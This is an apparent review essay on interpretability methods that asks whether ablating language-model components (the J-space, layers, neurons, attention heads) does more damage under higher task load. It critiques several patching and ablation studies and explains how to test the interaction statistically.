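For one passage with lines of about 46 characters, no numbers appeared near the top of the lens output during the continuation task. Numbers appeared at 20 positions when the model had to state the line length, and at even more when it had to give only the first letter of that number, although it never wrote a number there. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. The stated length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the line breaks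 did not move. The other passages followed the same pattern.

Of Anthropic's fixed-text tests, this one comes closest to varying load. Giving the first letter of the count takes one more operation than stating the count, and the count was more visible in the lens when the model had to give the first letter. But greater visibility doesn't establish that disrupting the J-space would do more damage. The answers followed the swap reliably in both tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model depended on the J-space more in the first-letter task.

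The unchanged line breaks are also weaker evidence than the unchanged continuations in Spanish. Swapping two quantities does almost nothing if both are close to zero, and numbers were essentially absent from the lens during continuation, so the intervention was probably much smaller there. The model must store the count somewhere else, and testing whether the count matters equally in all three tasks would require intervening on that other representation. The success rates are also imprecise because they come from only 8 and 11 passages.

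### Whether the J-space can fill up

A component might matter more under load simply because it can hold only a limited amount of information. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, question whether the evidence shows such a limit. The theory behind Anthropic's comparison, which these two neuroscientists helped develop, holds that the brain has a workspace of limited capacity that makes selected information available to many processes. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space serves flexible tasks selectively. They discussed drafts with Anthropic's researchers, so their commentary is informed, but it is not a separate replication.

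One of their reservations is that the J-space may be too large to create a strong bottleneck, since it holds about 25 active tokens and human working memory is usually thought to hold three or four items. They suggest that many of the tokens describe the same thing, and Anthropic's later analyses support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at any point, and one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, almost all 80 words in the category appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The number of active tokens is therefore a poor measure of how full the J-space is.

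Dehaene and Naccache also argued that the first draft did not demonstrate ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. Anthropic then gave the model words whose initial vectors mixed those of two country names. In the early layers, activations varied smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model they jumped to one country or the other. This shows a sharp choice between two readings of an input, but not that information enters the J-space suddenly as a task becomes more demanding.

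Two further tests in the commentary bear directly on ablation. In one, a passage implies a concept such as France without naming it, and the model is told either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's J-lens vector in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, but when told to name something else, the model failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. Only the instruction differed between the two tasks. The commentary gives only the ratio, so the failure rate could have risen from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

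In the other test, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impairs the prediction of the last word at longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent. This looks like a load interaction, but here the text gets longer as the gap grows, so an ablation at every position would also affect more positions.

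### Five questions about one passage

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, followed up these experiments in August with models whose weights are public. The main one was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt begins with a table that assigns symbols to four languages, followed by a passage of three sentences and then one of five instructions. For a Japanese passage, the table might assign K to Japanese and V to Swedish:

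| Condition | Instruction | Correct answer | Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Continue the passage | The real next sentence | 4 | 61.5% |
| Report | Name the language | Japanese | 4 | 98.0% |
| Flexible | Give the symbol for the passage's language | K | 4 | 94.0% |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | No | 2 | 94.0% |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its symbol | V | 4 | 100.0% |

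The main comparison is between the flexible and control conditions. They have the same context, answer format and accuracy, but only the flexible question requires the language.

Mazaheri first measured how visible the passage's language was in the lens at the end of the prompt. The main score is a percentile rank:

R = 1 − (number of tokens ranked above the language) / (vocabulary size − 1)

Over 200 passages, R averaged 0.089 higher in the flexible condition (95% interval 0.080 to 0.098). In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, that is a difference of about 22,000 places.

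The model identified the language even in the control condition. A single linear probe, trained on four of the conditions together, picked it out from 20 languages with an accuracy of 57.5% in the control condition and up to 80.8% in the report condition, compared with 9.0% when trained on shuffled labels. The language is available in some form whatever the question, and the question mainly changes whether it is in the form that the lens reads.

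### Where attention brings in the language

Mazaheri tested how information about the language reaches the end of the prompt by copying activations to that position from a donor prompt with a passage in another language. He then measured how far the donor's language rose in the lens's ranking three to five layers later. The table gives the effect for the flexible question. The first three columns use a logarithmic scale of rank, where +1 means the language moved ten times closer to the top.

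| Patched layer | Residual stream | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream, percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.001 |
| 36 | +0.44 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.007 |
| 39 | +1.91 | +1.62 | −0.40 | +0.014 |
| 42 | +1.60 | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.023 |
| 45 | +1.06 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.097 |
| 48 | +0.91 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.106 |

Measured by logarithmic rank, the effect of the residual stream at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at any tested layer below 36, depending on how the prompts were paired with donors. Most of this effect came through attention, while the feed-forward block at layer 39 had an effect in the opposite direction.

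The same patch had much less effect when the question did not require the language. Copying the attention output at layer 39 raised the donor's language by 1.610 in the flexible condition and 0.098 in the control condition, a ratio of about 16.5. At layer 36, the effects in the two conditions were within a fifth of each other, so not every patch near the end of the prompt produces this difference.

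A value of 1.610 is a 41-fold improvement in rank, and 0.098 is a 1.25-fold one. The size of the interaction depends on whether improvement is measured as a ratio of ranks or as a number of places. A move from 410th place to 10th is a 41-fold improvement but covers only 400 places, while a move from 5,000th to 4,000th is a 1.25-fold improvement but covers 1,000. Such starting points are plausible. In one example, the passage's language ranked sixth at layer 39 in the flexible condition and around 21,000th in the control condition.

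The lens also measures the model's tendency to say a word, not its answer, so Mazaheri tested answers separately. Suppose the target passage is in Japanese, the donor passage is in Turkish, and each prompt has its own table of symbols. If patching the last 12 tokens transfers only the language, the model should answer with the symbol for Turkish in the target's table, which is usually the wrong answer to the donor's prompt.

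Up to layer 33, the patch did not make the model choose this symbol more often than the other wrong ones. At layer 36, the model chose it 7 to 11 percentage points more often than the others, and at layer 39, 30 to 40 points more often. Accuracy on the original question fell from 92% to about 81% at layer 36 and about 55% at layer 39. From layer 48 upwards, it fell to about 20%. At those layers, the patch probably replaced the target's late computation with the donor's nearly finished answer instead of transferring only the language.

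Part of the effect depended on the J-lens vector of the donor's language. Removing that direction from the patch eliminated 19% to 46% of the predicted wrong answers at layers 39 and 42. Removing a random direction, scaled to take away as much of the activation, made almost no difference, so the loss probably doesn't come from disturbing the activation in general.

A second model, gemma-4-31B-it, gave a similar result at 60% of its depth, compared with 56% to 66% in Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 61% of the flexible questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy had too little room to fall for the drop to be interpretable.

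### Ablation under the different questions

Patching shows what effects an activation can have. To test whether the model depends on the activation, Mazaheri ablated the residual stream at layer 39 over the last 12 tokens, replacing it with its mean over other prompts that asked the same question. Each condition used 50 passages.

| Condition | Intact accuracy | Change with mean ablation | Change with zero ablation |
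|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 98% | −60 points | −44 points |
| Flexible | 96% | −12 points | −64 points |
| Control | 92% | +8 points | −50 points |

With mean ablation, this is a crossover between the control and flexible conditions, so the result does not depend on the scale of the score. With zero ablation, performance drops sharply in all three conditions, which shows only that the model needs a residual stream.

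But the increase in the control condition may have a trivial cause. If most of the passages contain no question mark, the average activation under the control question already favours "No", and a model given this average can answer correctly without using the passage. In the other conditions, the average is taken over 20 languages and doesn't help in this way. A control question whose answers are spread evenly over four options would remove the problem.

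The damage from ablation also does not consistently increase with the amount of work. The flexible question requires the model to identify the language and then look up a symbol, yet mean ablation did five times as much damage when the model only had to name the language. Zero ablation did more damage on the flexible question. The experiment supports the claim that this activation matters when the model needs the language, but not that it matters more as the number of steps grows.

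The attention output at layer 39 showed the 16.5-fold difference in patching, but mean-ablating it lowered accuracy by only 2 points in both the report and flexible conditions, and neither drop was distinguishable from zero. The ablation therefore did not show that this component is necessary under demand, even though it carries far more of the language then. Other heads might have compensated, or the measure might have been too coarse.

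### What equal accuracy rules out

Accuracy was 94.0% in both the flexible and control conditions, so the flexible question was no harder as measured by errors. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy was 42.0% on the flexible question and 98.5% on the control. The difference in visibility was 0.260, nearly three times the 0.089 found in the main model, but an automatic check that Mazaheri had built in rejected this result because the difference in difficulty could explain it.

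The model was equally accurate on both questions, but guessing would give a higher score on the control question, which has two options, than on the flexible one, which has four. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, the model scored 0.88 on the control question and 0.92 on the flexible one, a small difference that the raw accuracies don't show.

The model could also be closer to a mistake in one condition. If it is 94% accurate on both questions, but by a narrow margin on one and a wide margin on the other, the same damage will cause more errors on the first. Song and Zheng's pruning experiment revealed such a difference between two groups of problems with perfect scores. Matching the log-odds of the correct answer item by item would be a stricter test than matching average accuracy.

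Tasks with equal accuracy can still require different computation. The flexible question requires the model to infer the language and look up its symbol, while the control question requires neither. The supplied condition keeps the lookup but tells the model which language to use. The passage's language was more visible by 0.050 in the flexible condition than in the supplied one, and the difference was positive in all four models tested. This suggests that inferring the language has an effect beyond that of the lookup. But accuracy in the supplied condition was 100%, so this comparison matches computation more closely but no longer matches accuracy.

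The contribution of the lookup itself remains unclear. Comparing the supplied condition with the control gave a difference of +0.039 in percentile rank but −1.26 in the language's log-probability in the lens relative to that of comparable tokens. The percentile difference was negative in one of the other three models.

### Ways to get a misleading result

Mazaheri demonstrated several errors by making them deliberately or by measuring the same thing in two ways. The flexible question needs a table with an entry such as "Japanese → K", and the actual design prints this table in every prompt. Printing it only in the flexible prompt meant that the word "Japanese" appeared in one condition and not in the other. This raised the difference in visibility from 0.089 to 0.113, an inflation of 26%, although the language mattered no more to the task.

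The percentile rank has a ceiling that hides where the effect occurs. In a vocabulary of this size, first place and 25th place differ by only 0.0001. In the flexible condition, 92% of the values at layers 40 to 44 were above 0.999, which left almost no room for an increase. In the patching table, the percentile rank makes layer 48 look most important, while the logarithmic rank peaks at layer 39. A high percentile can also mean little. A value of 0.9953 in the control condition corresponded to about 1,155th place, and none of the top tokens were related to language.

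An effect on the lens is also an unreliable guide to an effect on the answer. On the same 80 pairs of prompts, Mazaheri patched the residual stream at layer 39, the attention output at that layer, and a single head within it:

| Patched component | Rise of donor's language (logarithmic rank) | Shift towards predicted wrong answer | New predicted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.83 | 2.56 | 29 of 80 |
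| Attention output | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1 of 80 |
| One attention head | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0 of 80 |

The first column varies by 12%, while the second varies 7.4-fold. Someone who measured only the lens would conclude that the head was almost as important as the entire residual stream. The 16.5-fold difference is also a difference in the lens, so the same problem limits what we can conclude from it.

The choice of donors affected which components seemed to matter. In a second task, where the model tracked objects as they changed places, four random pairings of prompts with donors produced 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components out of 42. Only 14 were significant in all four pairings, and most of those whose significance varied were single attention heads.

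### Adding a second task

Changing the question usually changes the scored answer. A dual-task design avoids this by keeping the scored question the same and adding a second task. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) combined reading with arithmetic. The models answered yes-or-no questions about who did what in sentences that were either plausible ("The bartender blended the cocktail") or implausible ("The cocktail blended the bartender").

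The experiment had three conditions. In the single task, the model read an ordinary sentence. In the noisy task, the words were interleaved with sums that the model had to ignore. In the dual task, it received the same mixture but had to solve the sums before answering the question. The noisy and dual tasks differ only in the instruction, so comparing them isolates the extra work much better than comparing the single and dual tasks, where the input also becomes longer and messier.

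Emura and Sugawara expected models under load to rely more on what usually happens and less on grammar. For each item, they calculated

D = (plausible − implausible accuracy, dual task) − (plausible − implausible accuracy, noisy task)

A positive D means that the second task hurts the understanding of implausible sentences more. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini generally showed this effect, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed near 100% accuracy. The other four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, generally did as badly in the noisy condition, where they only had to ignore the sums, as when they had to solve them. Without the noisy condition, solving the sums might have seemed to lower accuracy in all seven models.

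The conditions still differ in more than the instruction, because a model that writes out its sums before answering puts more text between the sentence and the answer. The analysis also excluded trials with wrong sums, which ensures that the models did both tasks but may remove the trials where the load was highest.

Emura and Sugawara measured only behaviour, without intervening on any component. Outside researchers could not easily ablate components of the models that showed the shift, because OpenAI does not publish their weights. The open models in the study showed little difference between the noisy and dual tasks.

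In a related test by Anthropic's researchers, a model could hold two concepts in the J-space at once, even at the same token, but had difficulty solving a multi-step sum there while also holding an unrelated concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate and consistent with limited capacity. The test shows that the two tasks compete, but it does not compare the damage from an ablation with and without the second task.

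Such a comparison would measure the load interaction on the same sentences and scored questions, with the noisy task as the low load and the dual task as the high load. The researcher would also have to score the sums, because ablating a component might make the model stop doing the arithmetic. Its comprehension could then improve because it is doing only one task, and a component that matters under load would seem to matter less. Having the model copy out a fixed string of digits in the noisy task, equal in length to its answers to the sums, would keep the amount of text before the scored answer the same.

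## Experiments on harder problems and comparisons across many tasks

Mathematics benchmarks and multi-step questions are already graded by difficulty or number of steps, so researchers can test a component on easy and hard problems without designing a new task. These problems also resemble what people use language models for more closely than letter sequences and lists of foods do. The disadvantage is that a harder problem often also has a longer text, a longer answer and a different subject.

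### Whether harder problems use more layers

A transformer passes each token through its layers once. If it solves a problem in several steps without writing them down, each step has to happen in a later layer than the one before, so a four-step question should use more layers than a two-step one. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this prediction in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B.

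Their main experiment skips one layer at a time:

1. Run a prompt and save the residual stream at every layer.
2. Run it again, but pass the residual stream around layer s unchanged.
3. For each later layer, measure how much its own contribution to the stream changes, relative to the original size of that contribution.
4. Take the largest change over all token positions and all prompts.

They took the maximum because a model might need some late layers only occasionally. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens.

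On ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K, skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly changed its computations at later tokens, but changed the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the probabilities of the next token.

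To compare easy and hard problems, they summarized each set of results in a depth score. If e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l on all later layers at later tokens, the score is

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer matters. It was computed for MATH, a set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels, and for MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of hops. A two-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where an author was born, which takes two lookups. The number of hops therefore measures load, but the MATH levels are difficulty ratings that may not reflect the number of steps. With 20 random examples at each level, the depth score did not rise with either MATH difficulty or the number of hops. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

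Csordás and colleagues also applied residual erasure to individual prompts. They replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average over many GSM8K positions, then measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. This shows the layer after which the answer no longer depends on information from that token. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of Llama's layers, and numbers for later steps did not matter for longer than numbers for earlier ones. The Qwen models used more of their layers, but again about equally for each step.

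### What a flat depth score can hide

The depth score would stay the same if every layer's effect grew by the same factor on hard problems. Suppose skipping each of a model's four layers has effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on easy problems, which gives a depth score of 2.0. If the effects double to 8, 6, 4 and 2 on hard problems, the score is still 2.0, because the formula divides by their total. Each layer would have a load interaction that the score would not reflect.

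Csordás and colleagues also plotted the effects layer by layer and saw no sign that later layers matter more as problems get harder. However, these effects are changes in activations and probabilities, so they do not show whether skipping a layer causes more wrong answers on a four-hop question than on a two-hop one.

Taking the maximum also makes the results depend on a few unusual tokens. When Csordás and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on arithmetic, its later layers seemed to become much more important. In individual examples, the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. A longer problem also has more tokens to take the maximum over, so the measured effects can grow with length even if the typical effect does not.

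Another limitation of residual erasure is that it shows when the model stops reading a number from its original position, which may be earlier than when the model uses it. A model could copy all the numbers in a sum to the last token by the middle layers, then combine them there one step at a time in the later layers. The finding that Llama's late layers have little influence on each other is some evidence against this.

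*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports evidence of such a sequence in a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, as it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the Jacobian lens ranking first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, came only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the values affected the calculation at these depths. The researchers also studied two-step factual questions, such as one where the model has to think of "spider" to arrive at 8. Swapping the unspoken first step for another concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer did.

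So at least one model carries out successive steps in successive layers, but this does not show that it uses more layers for a longer sum. Researchers could test that by giving the model sums of two, three and four terms and recording the layer at which the answer first appears.

Training also seems to affect how models use depth. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic and examined four examples by hand. In all the models, later steps used deeper layers. The effect was clearest in MoEUT, which applies the same layers repeatedly, and in models that were not trained to predict the text of the question. A transformer can therefore learn to use more depth for later steps, even though the pretrained models in the study showed no sign of doing so.

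### Fourteen tasks without the J-space

Another approach is to ablate the same component on many different tasks and see where performance drops. Anthropic's researchers did this with the J-space, the sparse combinations of directions that dispose a model to say particular words. At each token position, they removed the residual stream's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left in place any vector whose word was among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not delete what the model was about to write.

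The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. On 50 two-step questions, the heavy version reduced accuracy from near-perfect to almost zero. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less. On both tests, the researchers compared the medium version with removing random directions.

They then ran all three versions on fourteen tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as a reference:

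| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) |
| Performance well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
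| Much more damage without written steps than with them | GSM8K |

The researchers conclude that the model can classify text and extract answers from it without the J-space, but needs it to form abstract descriptions of a context and generate text based on them.

The comparison with Haiku makes it less likely that the ablation weakened the model overall. A generally weaker Sonnet would probably do worse on all the tasks, as a smaller model usually does. If Haiku scores below Sonnet on the exam questions, then the ablated Sonnet beats Haiku on those questions but loses to it on translation, which is similar to a double dissociation.

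However, the two groups of tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In the five tasks where performance held up, the model chooses an option or a label, or picks words out of the prompt. In most of the others, it has to generate the answer itself. Exam and trivia questions both rely heavily on factual knowledge, but performance fell only on the trivia questions, which offer no options. The model can answer an exam question by ranking the right option above the wrong ones, while for a trivia question it has to rank the right answer above every other word in the vocabulary. The ablation may therefore impair the ability to produce an answer more than the ability to reason.

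### The same problems with and without written steps

The two versions of GSM8K avoid most of these differences. The model solves the same problems and gives the same kind of final answer, but in one version it writes out its working first and in the other it has to answer immediately. Anthropic's researchers suggest that writing down intermediate results means the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. If so, answering immediately puts a higher load on the J-space, and the greater damage in that version is a load interaction.

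The length of the answers cannot explain this result. The ablation applies at every token, so a long written solution gives it many more chances to cause an error. If accumulated errors were the main problem, the ablation should have reduced performance more in the version with written steps.

Different starting scores could explain part of the gap between answering immediately and writing out steps. The researchers report scores as a share of the intact model's score, and a model usually solves fewer problems when it has to answer immediately. If the intact model gets 60% right without written steps and 97% with them, lowering the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.5 in both cases would leave 42% of the first score and 91% of the second.

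The rule that exempts likely next tokens from ablation could also contribute. When the model is about to write "21" in its working, "21" is probably among its ten most likely next tokens, so the ablation doesn't remove it. When the model has to answer directly, it never writes the intermediate result "21", so the ablation can remove it. The ablation is then weaker when the model writes out its working, which is also when the model is more robust.

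A stricter test could vary how many steps of a correct solution the model is given, starting from none, and ask for the answer immediately. Each added step leaves the model less to work out internally, while the problem and the form of the answer stay the same. The researchers could ablate the J-space only at the token just before the answer, to keep the number of altered positions constant, and use one fixed rule for which words to spare.

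### When a benchmark falls to zero

A component can also seem essential for hard problems because the benchmarks have different floors. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with a way of passing information along a text that takes less computation. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers use linear attention and the other six use ordinary attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 blocks has parallel attention and state-space paths.

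When they removed all the components of one type, the GSM8K scores fell from 35% and 40% to zero in every case but one. Falcon without its state-space paths still got 3%. Borobia and colleagues describe mathematical reasoning as the most fragile ability in their tests. But the floor on GSM8K is essentially zero, while a model that guesses on the multiple-choice tests gets about 25%. The last two columns below show how much of the Qwen model's margin over guessing each ablation removed:

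| Benchmark | Guessing | Intact | Linear attention removed | Ordinary attention removed | Margin lost without linear attention | Margin lost without ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 35.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MMLU | 25% | 48.9% | 25.0% | 21.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 25% | 74.2% | 26.1% | 22.7% | 98% | 100% |
| HellaSwag (passage endings) | 25% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 34.1% | 93% | 66% |

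By this measure, the ablations destroyed the model's performance on exam and science questions about as completely as on mathematics. TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, has the opposite problem. Borobia and colleagues describe it as the most robust benchmark, but the intact models scored only 28.5% and 22.3% on it, so their scores had little room to fall.

Removing random layers also did about as much damage as removing layers of one type. The Qwen model's average score over the five benchmarks was 19.9% after removing 18 random layers and 20.2% after removing the 18 linear attention layers. It was 20.6% after removing six random layers and 21.0% after removing the six ordinary attention layers. These ablations were so severe that almost any choice of layers would have had the same result.

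Smaller ablations are more informative. Borobia and colleagues removed one type of path from only a third of Falcon's blocks at a time. Here are the shares of the margin over guessing that the model lost:

| Removed paths | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space, middle third | 36% | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| Attention, middle third | 40% | 37% | 38% | 100% |
| State-space, last third | 9% | 12% | 10% | 60% |
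| Attention, last third | 5% | 16% | 8% | 35% |

In the last third, removing either type of path lowered scores on GSM8K much more than on the other tests. Errors accumulating over longer answers could cause this. An ablation that added a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at each token would spoil about 39% of 100-token answers but only 0.5% of one-token answers.

The middle third shows a more specific effect. Removing the attention paths there did somewhat more damage than removing the state-space paths on the three multiple-choice tests, but more than three times as much on GSM8K. The GSM8K figures come from only 50 problems per ablation, but the difference between 14 correct answers and none is unlikely to be chance. Attention in the middle of this model probably does something that GSM8K requires. It might look up numbers in the problem or follow the format of the eight solved examples in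 the prompt. To find out whether it matters more when there are more steps, researchers would have to compare short and long problems within GSM8K.

### Separate neurons for separate kinds of task

An ablation study can rule out general fragility if it includes several groups of components as well as several groups of tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

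Each problem comes in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every neuron at once instead of testing them one by one:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the score for the correct answer responds to a small change in the neuron's activation. A neuron gets a high attribution if its activation differs between the two versions of the problem and also affects the answer. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. They tested these neurons on a different task by replacing their activations with those from the alternative version of that task's problem.

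| Domain tested | Accuracy lost after ablating neurons from another task in the domain | Accuracy lost after ablating neurons from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 3.7 points |

The right-hand column roughly measures how fragile each kind of task is, because those neurons were selected for something else. Formal reasoning tasks lost less in that column than physical and social tasks did, so general fragility cannot explain why the formal tasks lost the most in the middle column. The difference between the two columns is statistically clear for every domain except social reasoning.

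Two further checks support the result. GPT-2, a small model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, did not have separate groups of neurons for the three kinds of reasoning. And after Han and colleagues adjusted for how similar the prompts' wording was, pairs of tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than pairs from different domains.

The size of the damage depends heavily on the method, however. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing activations with those from the alternative version lowered formal reasoning by 32.9 points and language by 19.6. Mean ablation lowered them by 8.0 and 6.2 points, and zero ablation by 6.2 and 8.5. Replacement does far more harm because the alternative version points the model towards a specific wrong answer, while ablation only removes information. With replacement and mean ablation, formal reasoning depends more on its own neurons than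 language does, but zero ablation gives the opposite result. With all three methods, neurons matter most within their own domain.

These results concern the kind of task rather than the amount of work, but the same data could be used to test the effect of load. The battery includes sums with two numbers and sums with three. A researcher could select neurons on a different task, such as solving equations, and compare how much disabling them hurts performance on each kind of sum. Selecting them on the two-number sums would bias the comparison toward that condition.

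Such a test would need to select problems differently from Han and colleagues, who kept only problems that the model answered correctly in both versions. This gives all tasks the same starting accuracy, but it removes more problems where the load is high. Only one of the six models passed the inclusion threshold for multiplying or dividing three numbers written out in words, and it got 69% of the pairs right. The remaining three-number problems would be the easiest ones for the model, which could hide an effect of load.

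### Components that track difficulty

A component can respond strongly to hard problems without helping to solve them. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict a math problem's difficulty rating from the activation at its last token. They looked for attention heads in the last layer whose output raised the probe's prediction on hard problems or lowered it on easy ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified four heads that responded to easy problems and four that responded to hard ones.

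Lee and colleagues tested these heads by doubling the output of the "hard" heads and reducing that of the "easy" heads to a tenth. For problems with a rating of 3, this raised the probe's average prediction from 2.7 to 3.8. The opposite intervention lowered it to 1.6. These results are weaker causal evidence than they seem. Lee and colleagues had selected the heads for their effect on that same probe, so amplifying them was bound to change its prediction.

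They therefore repeated the experiment with a separate probe that had not been used to select the heads. In a version of the Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, changing the selected heads to make problems seem easier lowered the predicted rating by 0.65, compared with 0.07 for random heads. But in the original Qwen model, where the selected heads had shown the clearest pattern, changing them lowered the rating by only 0.14, compared with 0.37 for random heads.

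It is also uncertain how much the probe measures difficulty itself. In the original Qwen model, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the human ratings, but the correlation fell to 0.10 after Lee and colleagues controlled for the problem's length and topic and the model's uncertainty about its first token. Hard problems tend to come from certain topics, so if the model represents the topic, a probe could use that to predict the rating.

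Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not show that the model needs these heads to solve hard problems. Lee and colleagues measured the heads' effect on the probe and on the length of the answers, but did not report their effect on accuracy. The heads are also in the last layer, so they cannot pass an intermediate result to a later layer. They can affect the rest of a solution only by changing which token the model writes next.

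The "hard" heads' effect on answer length could still produce a misleading load interaction. In one test, amplifying these heads shortened the answers to problems rated 3 from 809 tokens to 692. In another test on the same model, the opposite intervention also shortened answers, by 108 tokens on average, so length does not simply follow the difficulty that the heads are supposed to signal. If an ablation makes a model stop too early, accuracy will probably fall most on problems that need long solutions, as Dager and colleagues' damaged network failed on long words.

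Researchers could check for this by giving the model a solution that is complete except for the final answer, and measuring the log-probability of that answer with and without the heads. They could then have the model write the whole solution. If the heads mattered only in the second test, and mainly on problems with long solutions, the most likely explanation would be that the heads affect how the model writes its solutions rather than the final step of the calculation.

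## Estimating the interaction and choosing controls

Suppose that ablating a component lowers a model's score significantly at high load but not at low load. Showing that the component matters more under load requires comparing the two effects with each other, but each of these tests only compares one effect with zero.

### Two significance tests do not test a difference

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a numerical example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. (The standard error is how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample.) The larger estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it is significant (p = 0.012). The smaller is one standard error from zero, so it is not significant. The difference between them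 is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is 1.1 standard errors from zero. If these were the ablation effects at high and low load, the data would be compatible with no load interaction.

Even very different p-values can come from similar effects. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p = 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which most would ignore. These correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If two identical experiments produced them, the difference between the estimates would again be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

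Researchers often compare the significance levels of two effects instead of testing the difference between them. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers had reason to compare two effects. Of these, 78 tested the difference, while 79 compared significance levels at least once. In about a third of those 79, the missing test would clearly have been significant, so the conclusion was probably right anyway. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also describe researchers who call an effect specific to one brain area because damage there had a significant effect and damage elsewhere did not. Researchers can make the same mistake with attention heads.

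The standard error of 14.1 applies when the two effects come from separate samples. If a researcher measures both effects on matched items and the effects correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is √(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 10) = 6.3, and the same difference of 15 is 2.4 standard errors from zero. Separate error bars for each load therefore can't show whether a paired difference is significant, so a paper has to report the uncertainty of the difference.

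### Estimating the interaction from paired passages

To make use of this correlation, a researcher can write each passage in a low-load and a high-load version, for example with the same story and questions but two names or eight. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. For each item, calculate the ablation effect on a score such as the log-odds of the correct answer.
2. For each passage j, average these effects within each version and subtract, which gives D_j = (average effect at high load) − (average effect at low load).
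3. Average D_j over all passages. This is the estimated load interaction.
4. Draw the same number of passages at random with replacement, keep all the items that belong to each, and recompute the average. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

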